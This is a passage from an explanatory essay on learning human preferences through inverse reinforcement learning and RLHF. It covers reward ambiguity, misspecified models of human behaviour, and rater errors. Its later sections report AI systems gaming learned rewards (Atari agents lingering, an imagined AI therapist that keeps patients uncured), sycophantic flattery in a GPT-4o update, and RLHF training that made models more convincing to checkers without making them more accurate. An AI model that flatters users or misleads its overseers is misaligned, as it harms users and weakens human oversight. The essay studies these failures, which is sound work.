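If changing the environment exposes the ambiguity about Ruth's rewards, watching her in more than one environment should reduce it. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021) proved this for a person who follows a Boltzmann-style rule with a known β. If the robot sees her act on the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, it can recover the rewards up to a constant.

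The jammed door shows how this works. Ruth knows it is jammed, so she is choosing between sitting in A, which pays 1, and pushing pointlessly, which pays 0. Both leave her in A, so the future is the same either way. With β = 1 she sits 73% of the time, which tells the robot that the gap between the two rewards is 1. Under a shaped reward function, the gap would be

1 + 0.9(Φ(A) − Φ(B)),

and this equals 1 only if Φ(A) = Φ(B). The potential of 10 for B is ruled out, since with those rewards she would push more than 99.9% of the time. If both potentials equal some number c, shaping adds −0.1c to every reward, which changes none of her choices in either house.

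Changing the discount factor has the same effect. If, for one afternoon, Ruth cared only about the next minute, she would again sit in A 73% of the time, even with the door working, because B's later rewards would not affect her choice.

The theorem requires the environments to be different enough, because a change such as repainting the door would add no information. The rewards also have to stay fixed while the environment changes, and Ruth has to know about the change. Rawat and Rust call the ability to run such experiments a luxury. Ordinary life provides some variation without experiments, such as holidays, power cuts and broken appliances, and this may be enough for a household robot. It helps much less with ambitious value learning, where the robot needs to know what Ruth would want in circumstances nobody has lived through.

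### How much ambiguity a task can tolerate

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turned such results into a general method in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They worked out which changes to the reward function each kind of data could never detect, even in unlimited amounts, and which changes make no difference to each use of the reward function. A kind of data is good enough for a use if none of the changes it cannot detect would affect that use.

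Perfectly optimal behaviour fits the widest range of rewards. If Ruth always goes to B and stays there, the robot learns that B is better but not by how much, and staying there could be worth 2 or 50. Her lapses help show how much, because under the Boltzmann formula their frequency depends on how much reward she loses by each one. Boltzmann-rational behaviour still doesn't reveal shaping or what the paper calls S′-redistribution. Suppose a sticky door opens on half of Ruth's pushes. She behaves the same whether every push is worth 0 or a push is worth +6 when the door opens and −6 when it doesn't, because the average is the same. If someone then oils the hinge so that the door always opens, a push is worth 0 under the first reward and 6 under the second.

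Comparisons of short clips can reveal shaping that demonstrations can't. A rater might watch one clip of Ruth staying in A and another of her leaving for B. If the rater judges only the rewards earned during each clip, they would prefer staying 73% of the time under the true rewards and leaving almost every time under the shaped ones. But a rater who thinks about where each clip leads would prefer leaving even under the true rewards, so the comparisons would be as ambiguous as Ruth's own behaviour.

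### Comparisons of answers to the same prompt

Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answers raters choose, so the constant can't be inferred from their choices. They would choose the same way whether the citric acid and vinegar answers were worth 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. The constant can be different for another prompt, such as a request for a poem, so comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't show how rewards for the two prompts relate.

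This is harmless for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because the reward only has to rank answers to the same prompt. In DPO the constant cancels along with Z(x). It matters once a system can influence which prompt comes next. Suppose the reward model adds 10 to every answer in small talk and nothing to answers about descaling, and a developer trains an assistant on its total reward over a conversation, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Steering Ruth into small talk at the next turn then adds 9 to the assistant's total, while recommending citric acid instead of vinegar adds only 1.

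Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards, since larger rewards with a smaller β predict the same choices. Someone who picks one answer 73% of the time could have a strong preference and choose carelessly, or have a weak preference and choose very carefully. A developer with one reward model can adjust the penalty on drift from the pretrained model to suit the rewards' scale.

Adding up the preferences of different people is harder. Suppose Ruth picks coffee over tea 73% of the time, her sister picks tea over coffee 88% of the time, and the robot can make only one pot. If β is 1 for both, Ruth's preference has size 1 and her sister's has size 2, so the robot should make tea. If the sister's β is 4 instead, her preference has size 0.5 and the robot should make coffee. Their choices between drinks can't reveal which values of β are correct. Researchers usually set the scale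 by assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026), for example, fixes the equivalent of β at 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units.

### The same problem in econometrics

Economists were working on this problem before IRL had a name. In 1987 John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine, and inferred the costs that would explain his decisions. Economists use models of this kind, called dynamic discrete choice models, to predict responses to untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe work from 2022 that inferred Danish households' preferences about cars under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then calculated what would happen if Denmark lowered that tax and raised the one on petrol.

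In dynamic discrete choice models, people don't make mistakes. Each option has some extra value that the person can see and the economist can't, and the person picks the option with the highest total value. If these extra values follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. Under this assumption, Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that dynamic discrete choice and maximum-entropy IRL, the modern Boltzmann-style version, give the same values and choice probabilities, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish them.

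The two readings can nevertheless imply opposite actions for a robot. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to Ruth on average and tea 0, and she makes coffee 73% of the time. If her teas are mistakes, her choices are worth 0.73 on average, and a robot that always made coffee would raise that to 1. If she makes tea for reasons the robot can't see, such as a sore throat, her choices are worth log(e + 1), or about 1.31, and the same robot would lower that to 1. Even a robot that knew her average rewards exactly couldn't tell from her choices whether it should always make coffee or let her choose.

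Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with showing in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left in such a model when the dynamics and the discount factor are known. Economists usually remove it by setting the reward for one action in each state in advance, as an anchor. In the bus study, the anchor action is engine replacement.

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because some reward function that satisfies it will fit whatever the person does. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor can produce wrong predictions when the environment changes. Both are right, as Ruth's two rooms show. Suppose an economist assumes that doing nothing is worth 0 and so anchors the reward for staying at 0 in both rooms. The reward for moving to B then has to be 8, and the reward for returning −11. These rewards fit all her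 behaviour, but they imply that she should push at a jammed door. If the economist had instead anchored the reward for going through the door at 0, the method would have recovered every reward correctly, because the true value of that reward is 0.

| | True rewards | Shaped, Φ(B) = 10 | Staying anchored at 0 | Log of Ruth's choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.88 |
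| Move to B | 0 | 9 | 8 | −0.53 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Return to A | 0 | −10 | −11 | −3.39 |
| Gain from settling in B instead of staying in A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Better action in A when the door jams | Stay | Push | Push | Push |

The last column uses a strange reward function that requires no inference. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that Ruth takes it. In the economists' model, where the value of an action takes into account the hidden extras still to come, she leaves A 59% of the time, so the reward for leaving is the logarithm of 0.59, or −0.53. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly because they only restate it. With the door jammed, they predict that she will keep pushing 59% of the time, but with her true rewards she would push only 27%.

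Van der Laan and colleagues proved that this reward function still gives the right difference in value between any two plans, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. That is why every column of the table has a gain of 8. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes that comparing plans in a familiar setting does not require recovering the reward itself. Recovering it is necessary when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the rewards. The paper also notes that the model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model is true of Ruth.

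### Evidence and convention

Some of these methods reduce ambiguity by adding new facts about the person, such as their behaviour in a second environment or a record of outcomes. In the 2025 work, for example, a medical researcher can fix the average reward under standard care from historical data on how patients fared. Setting β to 1 and anchoring the reward for staying at 0 for convenience are conventions, not measurements. They are useful as long as the learned reward isn't used to answer questions whose answers depend on them.

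An anchor can also be a claim about the world, in which case it is only as reliable as that claim. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of online serial fiction readers that assumes a reader who gives up on a story gets zero reward from it from then on. This is more plausible than assuming that doing nothing gives the same reward in every room of a house.

Another approach restricts the form of the reward. Adversarial IRL, a method from 2018, trains a classifier to tell an expert's steps from an imitator's, then extracts a reward from the classifier. In one experiment recounted by Rawat and Rust, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained purely by imitation failed completely, but the reward from adversarial IRL let the robot learn to crawl. Kang shows that the guarantee behind this method holds only if rewards depend only on the state, actions have deterministic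 results, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. Ruth's rewards break the first condition, since in room A she earns 1 for staying and 0 for leaving.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose among the equivalent reward functions by simplicity, as Ng and Russell did. They allow rewards to change over time and look for the function that changes least often, or the one that needs the fewest underlying features. If Ruth wants coffee before nine and quiet afterwards, one change at nine explains her behaviour better than a new desire every minute. Their method is efficient and guaranteed to return the fewest changes, and they tested it in small grid worlds. As they point out, a person who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. Choosing the simplest explanation gives the right answer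 only if the person's real rewards are simple in the way the method assumes.

### What the person believes

All these results also assume that the robot knows what Ruth expects her actions to do. If she pushes at the jammed door because she thinks it will open, a robot that assumes she knows it won't will conclude that she enjoys pushing. The usual assumption is that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption. When the reward is obvious, researchers can infer the beliefs instead. A 2025 study they cite assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used their choice of where to serve to infer how likely they thought each serve was to succeed.

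Even when an observer knows an agent's goal, not knowing its beliefs can make its behaviour impossible to predict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments to get the best average result. It has correctly learned that the first works for 60% of ordinary patients and the second for 40%, so it picks the first. It then meets patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. The system might believe that the first treatment works for 80% of these patients and the second for 20%, or that the first works for 40% and the second for 80%. Both beliefs fit everything it has seen and done, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

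Bellot and colleagues also found conditions under which an observer can rule out some actions in a new setting, although not in this example. They study people predicting AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to a robot predicting Ruth. The robot may know exactly how she likes her coffee and still not know whether she would use a new machine, because it doesn't know what she thinks the machine does.

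### Rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations

The work discussed so far takes the behavioural model as given. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what happens without one. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The robot sees only the behaviour and must infer both.

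Suppose Ruth makes coffee every morning. She may like coffee and act sensibly, or she may hate coffee and reliably do whatever is worst for her. Her behaviour is the same in both cases because the action that maximises a reward function R also minimises −R. Likewise, changing the sign of both β and the rewards in the Boltzmann formula leaves every probability unchanged. A third possibility is that she wants nothing, and her planner produces the same action whatever the rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

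Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, gives little reason to choose the rational explanation of Ruth over the anti-rational or indifferent one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The anti-rational explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the rational one. The indifferent explanation needs a program for her behaviour and an empty reward function. Every correct explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter.

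They also argued, without a full proof, that the right explanation is probably longer than these, because it has to specify both what Ruth does and which of her actions are mistakes. If she leaves the hob on every morning, "she wants it on" is shorter than "she wants it off but forgets when the phone rings". Simplicity helped Shehab and colleagues because they had already fixed the planner and were choosing only among rewards. When the planner is also unknown, a preference for simplicity tends to make the robot treat mistakes as wishes.

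The reply is that the robot can start with assumptions about people. If it assumes that they usually choose the better of two options when the choice is easy, β must be positive, which rules out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. It can also learn how Ruth makes mistakes in tasks where her aim is obvious, much like the method used to learn beliefs in the tennis study, and then assume that she makes similar mistakes at home. What she says can be evidence too. If she swears when she finds the hob on, the robot has good evidence that she wanted it off, provided it assumes that her swearing is sincere.

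Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a learner can infer what a person wants if it is given assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. Listening to what people say doesn't help, because speech is behaviour too, and a model in which people swear when they are pleased would fit it just as well. Their theorem therefore rules out learning human values from only behaviour and a preference for simpler explanations, however clever the learner. It is a much weaker objection to a robot whose designers supply a reasonable account of human psychology, though they may get that account wrong. Language models make such an account easier to supply, since people have written a great deal about everyday mistakes such as forgetting the hob.

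Reward models rest on the same kind of assumption. Developers who use the Bradley-Terry formula assume that raters tend to pick the better answer. Under the opposite assumption, that raters tend to pick the worse one, a reward model with every sign reversed would fit the same choices equally well. Developers don't worry about this because they can read the highest-scoring answers and see that they are good, but that check relies on their own judgement of what people want.

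## How much a wrong model of human behaviour distorts the learned reward

Suppose Ruth can have instant coffee now, worth 1 to her, or filter coffee one step later, worth 1.5. She is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the filter coffee is worth only 0.75 to her when she chooses, and she takes the instant. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that filter coffee is worth less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, to her, because otherwise she would have waited.

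Watching Ruth for longer doesn't correct the mistake. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the gap of 0.25 between the two options leads her to choose instant 56% of the time. A robot that knows instant is worth 1, and has seen enough mornings to estimate this gap, solves 1 − 0.9x = 0.25 and gets x = 0.83. It will then serve her instant even when both coffees are ready, although she prefers the other one. A robot that assumed 0.5 instead of 0.9 would get the correct answer of 1.5 from the same mornings. The error here therefore comes entirely from misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how Ruth behaves.

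In this case, a small error in the assumed discount factor causes only a small error in the learned reward. If Ruth's true discount factor were 0.88, the robot would value filter coffee at 1.47, which is close enough for most purposes. Researchers disagree about whether nearly correct assumptions generally lead to nearly correct rewards.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out which false assumptions do no harm. In their framework, the robot has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would explain Ruth's behaviour if its behavioural model were true. The model is robust to an error if, whatever Ruth's real rewards are, any reward function the robot could find this way is equivalent to them. Under the looser of their two standards, reward functions are equivalent if the same behaviour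 is best under both, while the stricter standard requires both to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

Suppose coffee is worth 2 to Ruth, tea 1 and cocoa 0, but she often makes cocoa because the tin is at the front of the cupboard. She makes coffee 67% of the time, cocoa 24% and tea 9%. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that coffee is worth about 1 more than cocoa, and cocoa about 1 more than tea. The robot meets the looser standard because it would still make coffee, but it fails the stricter one because it ranks cocoa above tea.

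| Assumed model | Finds the best behaviour if | Ranks all behaviour correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | The model is exactly true | Never guaranteed, even if the model is true |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only the weight on unpredictability is wrong |

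The optimality model assumes that whatever Ruth does is best for her, so it works only when she really does what is best for her. The Boltzmann model is more robust. A wrong β stretches or shrinks the inferred rewards without changing their order, although their scale matters when a robot weighs Ruth's preferences against her sister's. The model still infers the wrong rewards when Ruth makes the same mistake reliably, as she does with her hob. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that a person seeks reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices unpredictable, so her most frequent action may not be the most rewarding one.

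None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers usually pick the factor somewhat arbitrarily. But both of their standards require exact agreement. They presumed that a slightly wrong factor would give similar recommendations, and left that case for later work.

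### Measuring the distance between rewards

Studying slight errors requires a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance called STARC, because subtracting one set of rewards from the other doesn't work, as the earlier coffee and tea example showed.

For each reward function, STARC takes the version with the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. It then rescales this version so that the squares add up to 1. The distance between two reward functions is half the straight-line distance between their rescaled versions.

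If Ruth makes one drink after another and nothing else changes, rewards of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea become 0.5 and −0.5, and then 0.71 and −0.71. Rewards of 1,000 and 0 become the same two numbers, so their distance from the first pair is 0. Rewards of 0 and 0.001 become −0.71 and 0.71, so their distance from the first pair is 1, the largest possible. The reward learned by the robot that swapped tea and cocoa is 0.5 from the true reward. The reward learned by a robot that inferred Ruth didn't care what she drank would be just as far away.

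A small distance also means that following the wrong reward function loses little, as a share of the gap between the best and worst results available, while a large distance means that the loss is large for at least one choice.

### Assumptions that are only slightly wrong

The reassuring guess of 2022 fails in the worst case under this measure. If the robot's discount factor differs from Ruth's at all, an error below 0.5 can't be guaranteed in any environment where actions make a difference. This holds for all three standard models and for any other model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping. A parallel theorem covers errors about what actions lead to, even when they concern only one action in one state.

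To see why, suppose Ruth can walk straight to the kitchen or stop at the letterbox on the way. A second woman has the same tastes, except that she gains an extra 900 on reaching the letterbox and loses 1,000 on leaving it at the next step. If both women discount at 0.9, the extras are worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the two behave identically. A robot that assumes 0.89 will therefore infer the same reward function for both. But at 0.89 the second woman's extras are worth 900 − 890 = 10, so the robot ought to send her by way of the letterbox every time, even if Ruth should go straight to the kitchen. With one reward function for both women, it must be wrong about at least one of them. If the robot assumed 0.899 instead, extras ten times as large would cause the same error. The extras are an example of potential shaping, which no longer cancels out fully when the discount factor is wrong.

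Skalse and Abate illustrate errors about the environment with a slippery floor, where an attempt to step right leads straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each outcome, and another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for trying to step right, so a robot can't tell from a person's behaviour on this floor which of them she has. On a dry floor, where she always goes straight, the first gives 1 for stepping right and the second gives −1.

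Another theorem concerns small changes in the behaviour itself. If Ruth prefers coffee to tea by 0.001, she chooses coffee 50.025% of the time, and if she prefers tea by the same amount, she chooses coffee 49.975% of the time. Her behaviour is almost the same, but the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 1. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, because a large reward function can consist mostly of shaping that cancels out, leaving a tiny remainder that determines which options are preferred.

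These results are weaker evidence against IRL than they may seem. STARC doesn't account for the size of the stakes, and confusing those two preferences would leave Ruth only 0.001 worse off per drink. The letterbox example needs huge rewards that almost exactly cancel, which seems unlikely to describe anybody. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions in advance might avoid some of the problem, as long as the person's real one isn't excluded too. But they still call their results "a serious challenge" to using IRL to find out what people want, because no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of error.

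People may not have a constant discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites behavioural research, going back to at least 1981, suggesting that people discount hyperbolically. In a simple version, a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay. She prefers a reward of 1 now to 1.5 at the next step, because the later reward is worth only 1.5/2 = 0.75 to her. If both rewards are ten steps further off, they are worth 1/11 (0.091) and 1.5/12 (0.125), so she prefers to wait for the larger one. No constant discount factor predicts both choices. Researchers have built versions of IRL for people like this, and for people who dislike risk, but the 2024 work on sensitivity left open whether a similar theorem applies to hyperbolic discounters.

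### Evidence that the error can be mild

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They measured the error in the behavioural model by how far its predicted probabilities diverge from the person's real ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones. They also found that when actions vary continuously, like how hard to press a pedal, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose behaviour would still produce a very wrong reward. But the construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data, and they thought this unlikely to occur in practice.

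Their main theorem gives conditions under which

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where c measures how sharply each observed choice favours one value of the reward's parameters over its neighbours. Halving the divergence then halves the limit on the error. The main condition, called strong log-concavity, rules out cases in which an action becomes less popular as a reward rises and then more popular again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues thought that many natural biases satisfy it, although they also gave a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

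The theorem is more informative about the shape of the relationship than about its size. For example, the formula for short-sighted people gives an upper bound on the divergence of about 7.3 when there are two actions, rewards lie between −2 and 2, the true discount factor is 0.89 and the assumed one is 0.9. Even a model that predicted every choice by tossing a coin could never have a divergence above 0.69.

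The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more persuasive. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping or was short-sighted, and the learner had to infer how much reaching the goal was worth. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In all these simulations, small errors in the behavioural model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had travelled far enough sideways. As the learner's model moved from near-perfect piloting towards this imitation, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

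In each test, though, the learner had only one number to find, so it could not add 900 at a letterbox and subtract 1,000 afterwards. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Skalse and Abate also say that distance between parameters is a poor guide to whether two rewards lead to similar behaviour, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. The two sets of results are compatible. A wrong behavioural model does limited damage when the designer already knows most of the reward's structure. Theory provides no such assurance when almost any reward is possible, and ambitious value learning is much closer to that case.

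Other experiments, which Skalse and Abate summarise, also gave mixed results. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested many models of irrationality from psychology. Wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. According to Hong and colleagues, Chan's group also found that a learner that knows how a person is irrational can sometimes infer more from her than from a perfect decision-maker. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found in 2020 that a mistake about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic. If Ruth made tea because the coffee had run out, a robot that doesn't know this will draw the wrong conclusion from her sensible choice.

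A person may also overlook options she has. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) uses grid worlds in which a person must notice certain notches to reach one of the two goals. If she doesn't notice them and heads for the other goal, a robot that assumes she sees everything may conclude that she prefers that goal. The paper proposes inferring how she understands the world together with her rewards.

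### Small errors after optimisation

How much a wrong reward matters to Ruth depends on what a machine trained on it does. The subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists among Skalse's papers, is "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is the value lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one. It can be high even when training error is low, because training error is averaged over the data developers collected, while optimisation searches for whatever scores highest, including answers that rarely appeared in those data.

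Suppose a pretrained language model answers Ruth's question about descaling sensibly 9,999 times out of 10,000, and once invents an official-sounding instruction that would ruin the machine. Raters have almost never seen such an answer, and the reward model scores it 10 points too high, putting it 10 points above all the others. The reward model's average error on the pretrained model's answers is only 0.001 points. Under the penalised objective used in RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e^(10/β). With β = 1, Ruth gets the invented instruction 69% of the time after training.

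The penalty for straying from the starting model does help if β is high enough. The bad answer appears only 1.5% of the time with β = 2, but more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.5. Even if training made the one-in-10,000 answer certain, the penalty would be only β log 10,000, or about 9.2β. For a one-in-a-million answer, it would be 13.8β. The penalty therefore grows slowly as answers get rarer, and a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh it. Developers can raise β, but that also preserves more of the pretrained model's ordinary faults.

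Better reward models also help. If no error could exceed 10 points and the average error were a thousand times smaller, the bad answer would appear about 0.2% of the time with β = 1. But we can't tell from the average how large the rarest errors are.

### Mistaking means for ends

Raters who think ahead can introduce an error that optimisation makes much worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that give credit for being on the way to something good. Its example has three states, which could describe Ruth's attempts to attend a coffee tasting. On ordinary days, worth 0, she can enter a draw with a 1% chance of winning a place. If she wins, she joins a queue, where each step is worth −1. From the queue she can go in to the tasting, worth 100, and afterwards she returns to ordinary days. If she always enters the draw and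 always goes in, she averages about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the robot's learned reward function gives the queue +1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. If Ruth goes in whenever she can, the robot calculates an average of 0.99 per step, because she then has to wait a long time for another win. If she stays in the queue forever, it calculates an average of 1. So it keeps her in the queue, where she actually gets −1 per step, the worst average possible.

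Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of reward and long-run value. In this example, the long-run value of being in the queue is about 97 higher than that of an ordinary day, because the tasting comes next. A learned reward that is 97% true reward and 3% long-run value is enough to keep Ruth queuing. They proved that any fixed degree of confusion between the two, however slight, leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the chance of another attempt is small enough.

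A robot that mistakes value for reward receives credit for a promising state at every step it stays there, so it can gain by lingering. Potential shaping also gives credit for reaching promising states, but it subtracts that credit when the agent leaves, so lingering brings no gain.

The standard formula for learning from comparisons can lead to this mistake. Following Christiano and colleagues, it assumes that raters add up the rewards within each clip. If raters also consider what is likely to happen next, they will prefer a clip that ends in the queue to one that ends at home. Marklund and colleagues proved that when the clips show single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the long-run value.

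Something similar happened in Atari games in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder it had to climb on the way to a key. In *Private Eye*, an agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It might keep prompting patients to do this without ever curing them, because cured patients would leave and it would earn no more reward from them.

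The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems where the best states are hard to revisit and it is easy to stay in a promising but unrewarding state. They admit that their exact definition of confusion is probably too restrictive for real reward models. The Atari cases show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

### What would show that the results matter

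Skalse and Abate, Hong and colleagues, and Marklund and colleagues do not describe any deployed system that relies on their results. The theorem about discounting has little direct bearing on a chatbot's reward model, which scores a whole answer at once and assumes no discount factor. It would matter more for an agent that learned its objective from records of how people spend their days. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully, combining IRL with other kinds of data, and optimising in ways that allow for errors in the reward. The RLHF penalty is one way to allow for such errors, but developers were using it by 2019, before any of these papers appeared.

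Google Maps used IRL to improve its recommended routes, even though no simple behavioural model describes travellers exactly. This gives some reason for optimism, at least on familiar roads.

A more demanding test would use people whose goals the researchers know, such as players paid by their score in a game. Researchers could infer the reward from the players' behaviour under several assumed discount factors, train agents on a range of the reward functions that fit, and count the points the agents earn in the original game and in altered versions. A gradual drop in scores as the assumptions got worse would support Hong and colleagues, while a collapse after a small change in the assumptions would show that the worst-case theorems describe a practical danger. For language models, developers could train on the same reward model with several values of β and ask people to judge the answers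 after following them, for instance by checking whether the coffee machine still works a month later.

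## Whether rater errors are the old problem of human irrationality

Suppose a robot has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what Ruth would do after any sequence of observations. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay Shah later included in his value learning series, Christiano asked how such a robot could find even a reasonable approximation of what she wants. He called this the easy version of the problem because the robot never runs short of data, and he thought it was still wide open.

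According to the table, Ruth will leave the hob on tomorrow morning. A robot that copies her will leave it on too, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the robot imitate that person. To do better than Ruth, the robot needs a model of her mistakes so that it knows which of her actions not to copy. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair" in IRL.

Ordinary machine learning can't supply an error model, because it selects models by how well they predict behaviour. "Ruth wants the hob off but forgets" and "Ruth wants it on" predict the same behaviour, so predictive accuracy can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann later turned this point into a theorem. Christiano thought cognitive science might help, but that it would more likely show the question to be badly defined. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something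 like "reproductive success", which is not what people want a robot to maximise for them.

He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well and match experts, which reasonably describes language models. He therefore cared most about what such systems would still lack.

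### Errors that more comparisons confirm

RLHF asks people for judgements instead of demonstrations, but people also make mistakes when they judge. For example, one of two answers to Ruth's question about descaling might be shorter and better by 0.5. If length adds 1 to the longer answer's appeal, raters choose as if the longer answer were better by 0.5. With β = 1, they pick the shorter one σ(−0.5), or 38%, of the time.

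The chance that most raters happen to pick the shorter answer is 13% with ten comparisons and below 1% with 100, so more data makes the developer more confident in the wrong reward. The developer cannot detect the error from the data, because raters would have chosen the same way if the longer answer had been better by 0.5.

Training then exaggerates the mistake, as it did with the reassuring answer about vinegar. Raters preferred the longer answer only 62% of the time, but if the pretrained model is equally likely to write either answer and the RLHF penalty has a β of 0.1, the trained model gives Ruth the longer one more than 99% of the time.

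A developer can measure the effect of length by padding an answer with empty sentences and asking raters to compare the two versions. If they choose the padded version 73% of the time, length adds 1, and subtracting it recovers the true difference of 0.5. This works only if the padding is worthless, which the developer has to assume. That is easy to defend for empty sentences but harder for a sympathetic opening line, which Ruth might value.

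### Flattery and persuasion

Raters also reward agreement. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it affirms what a user seems to believe at the expense of the truth. Sharma and colleagues showed this behaviour in several commercial assistants in 2023. They also found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views (recounted in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). Human judgements had therefore contributed to the sycophancy.

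Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect. Shapira and colleagues have shown that the direction of drift depends on the answers the pretrained model already writes. If answers that endorse the user's view tend to earn higher learned rewards, training produces more of them. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with Ruth, and these all score 0.2 higher than the rest, which means raters would prefer them only 55% of the time. Training raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 55% with β = 1 in the RLHF penalty, and to 88% with β = 0.1.

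On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. It began rolling the update back three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model had done well in standard evaluations and users in a trial had seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

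The users who pressed those buttons were judging answers to their own questions, so flattery doesn't come only from hired raters who know too little about the person they are rating for. Ruth can also give a thumbs-up to an answer that is bad for her coffee machine.

Wen and colleagues tested in 2024 whether RLHF can make mistakes harder to spot. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and gave people three to ten minutes to check the results. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

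This differs from a fixed preference for long answers. Ruth forgets the hob equally often whatever the robot learns about her, but the raters in Wen's study made more mistakes because of what the model had learned. Even an error model that was accurate before training may therefore underestimate raters' mistakes afterwards. The raters had only a few minutes for each check, so the study is weaker evidence about raters who can spend an afternoon on one program.

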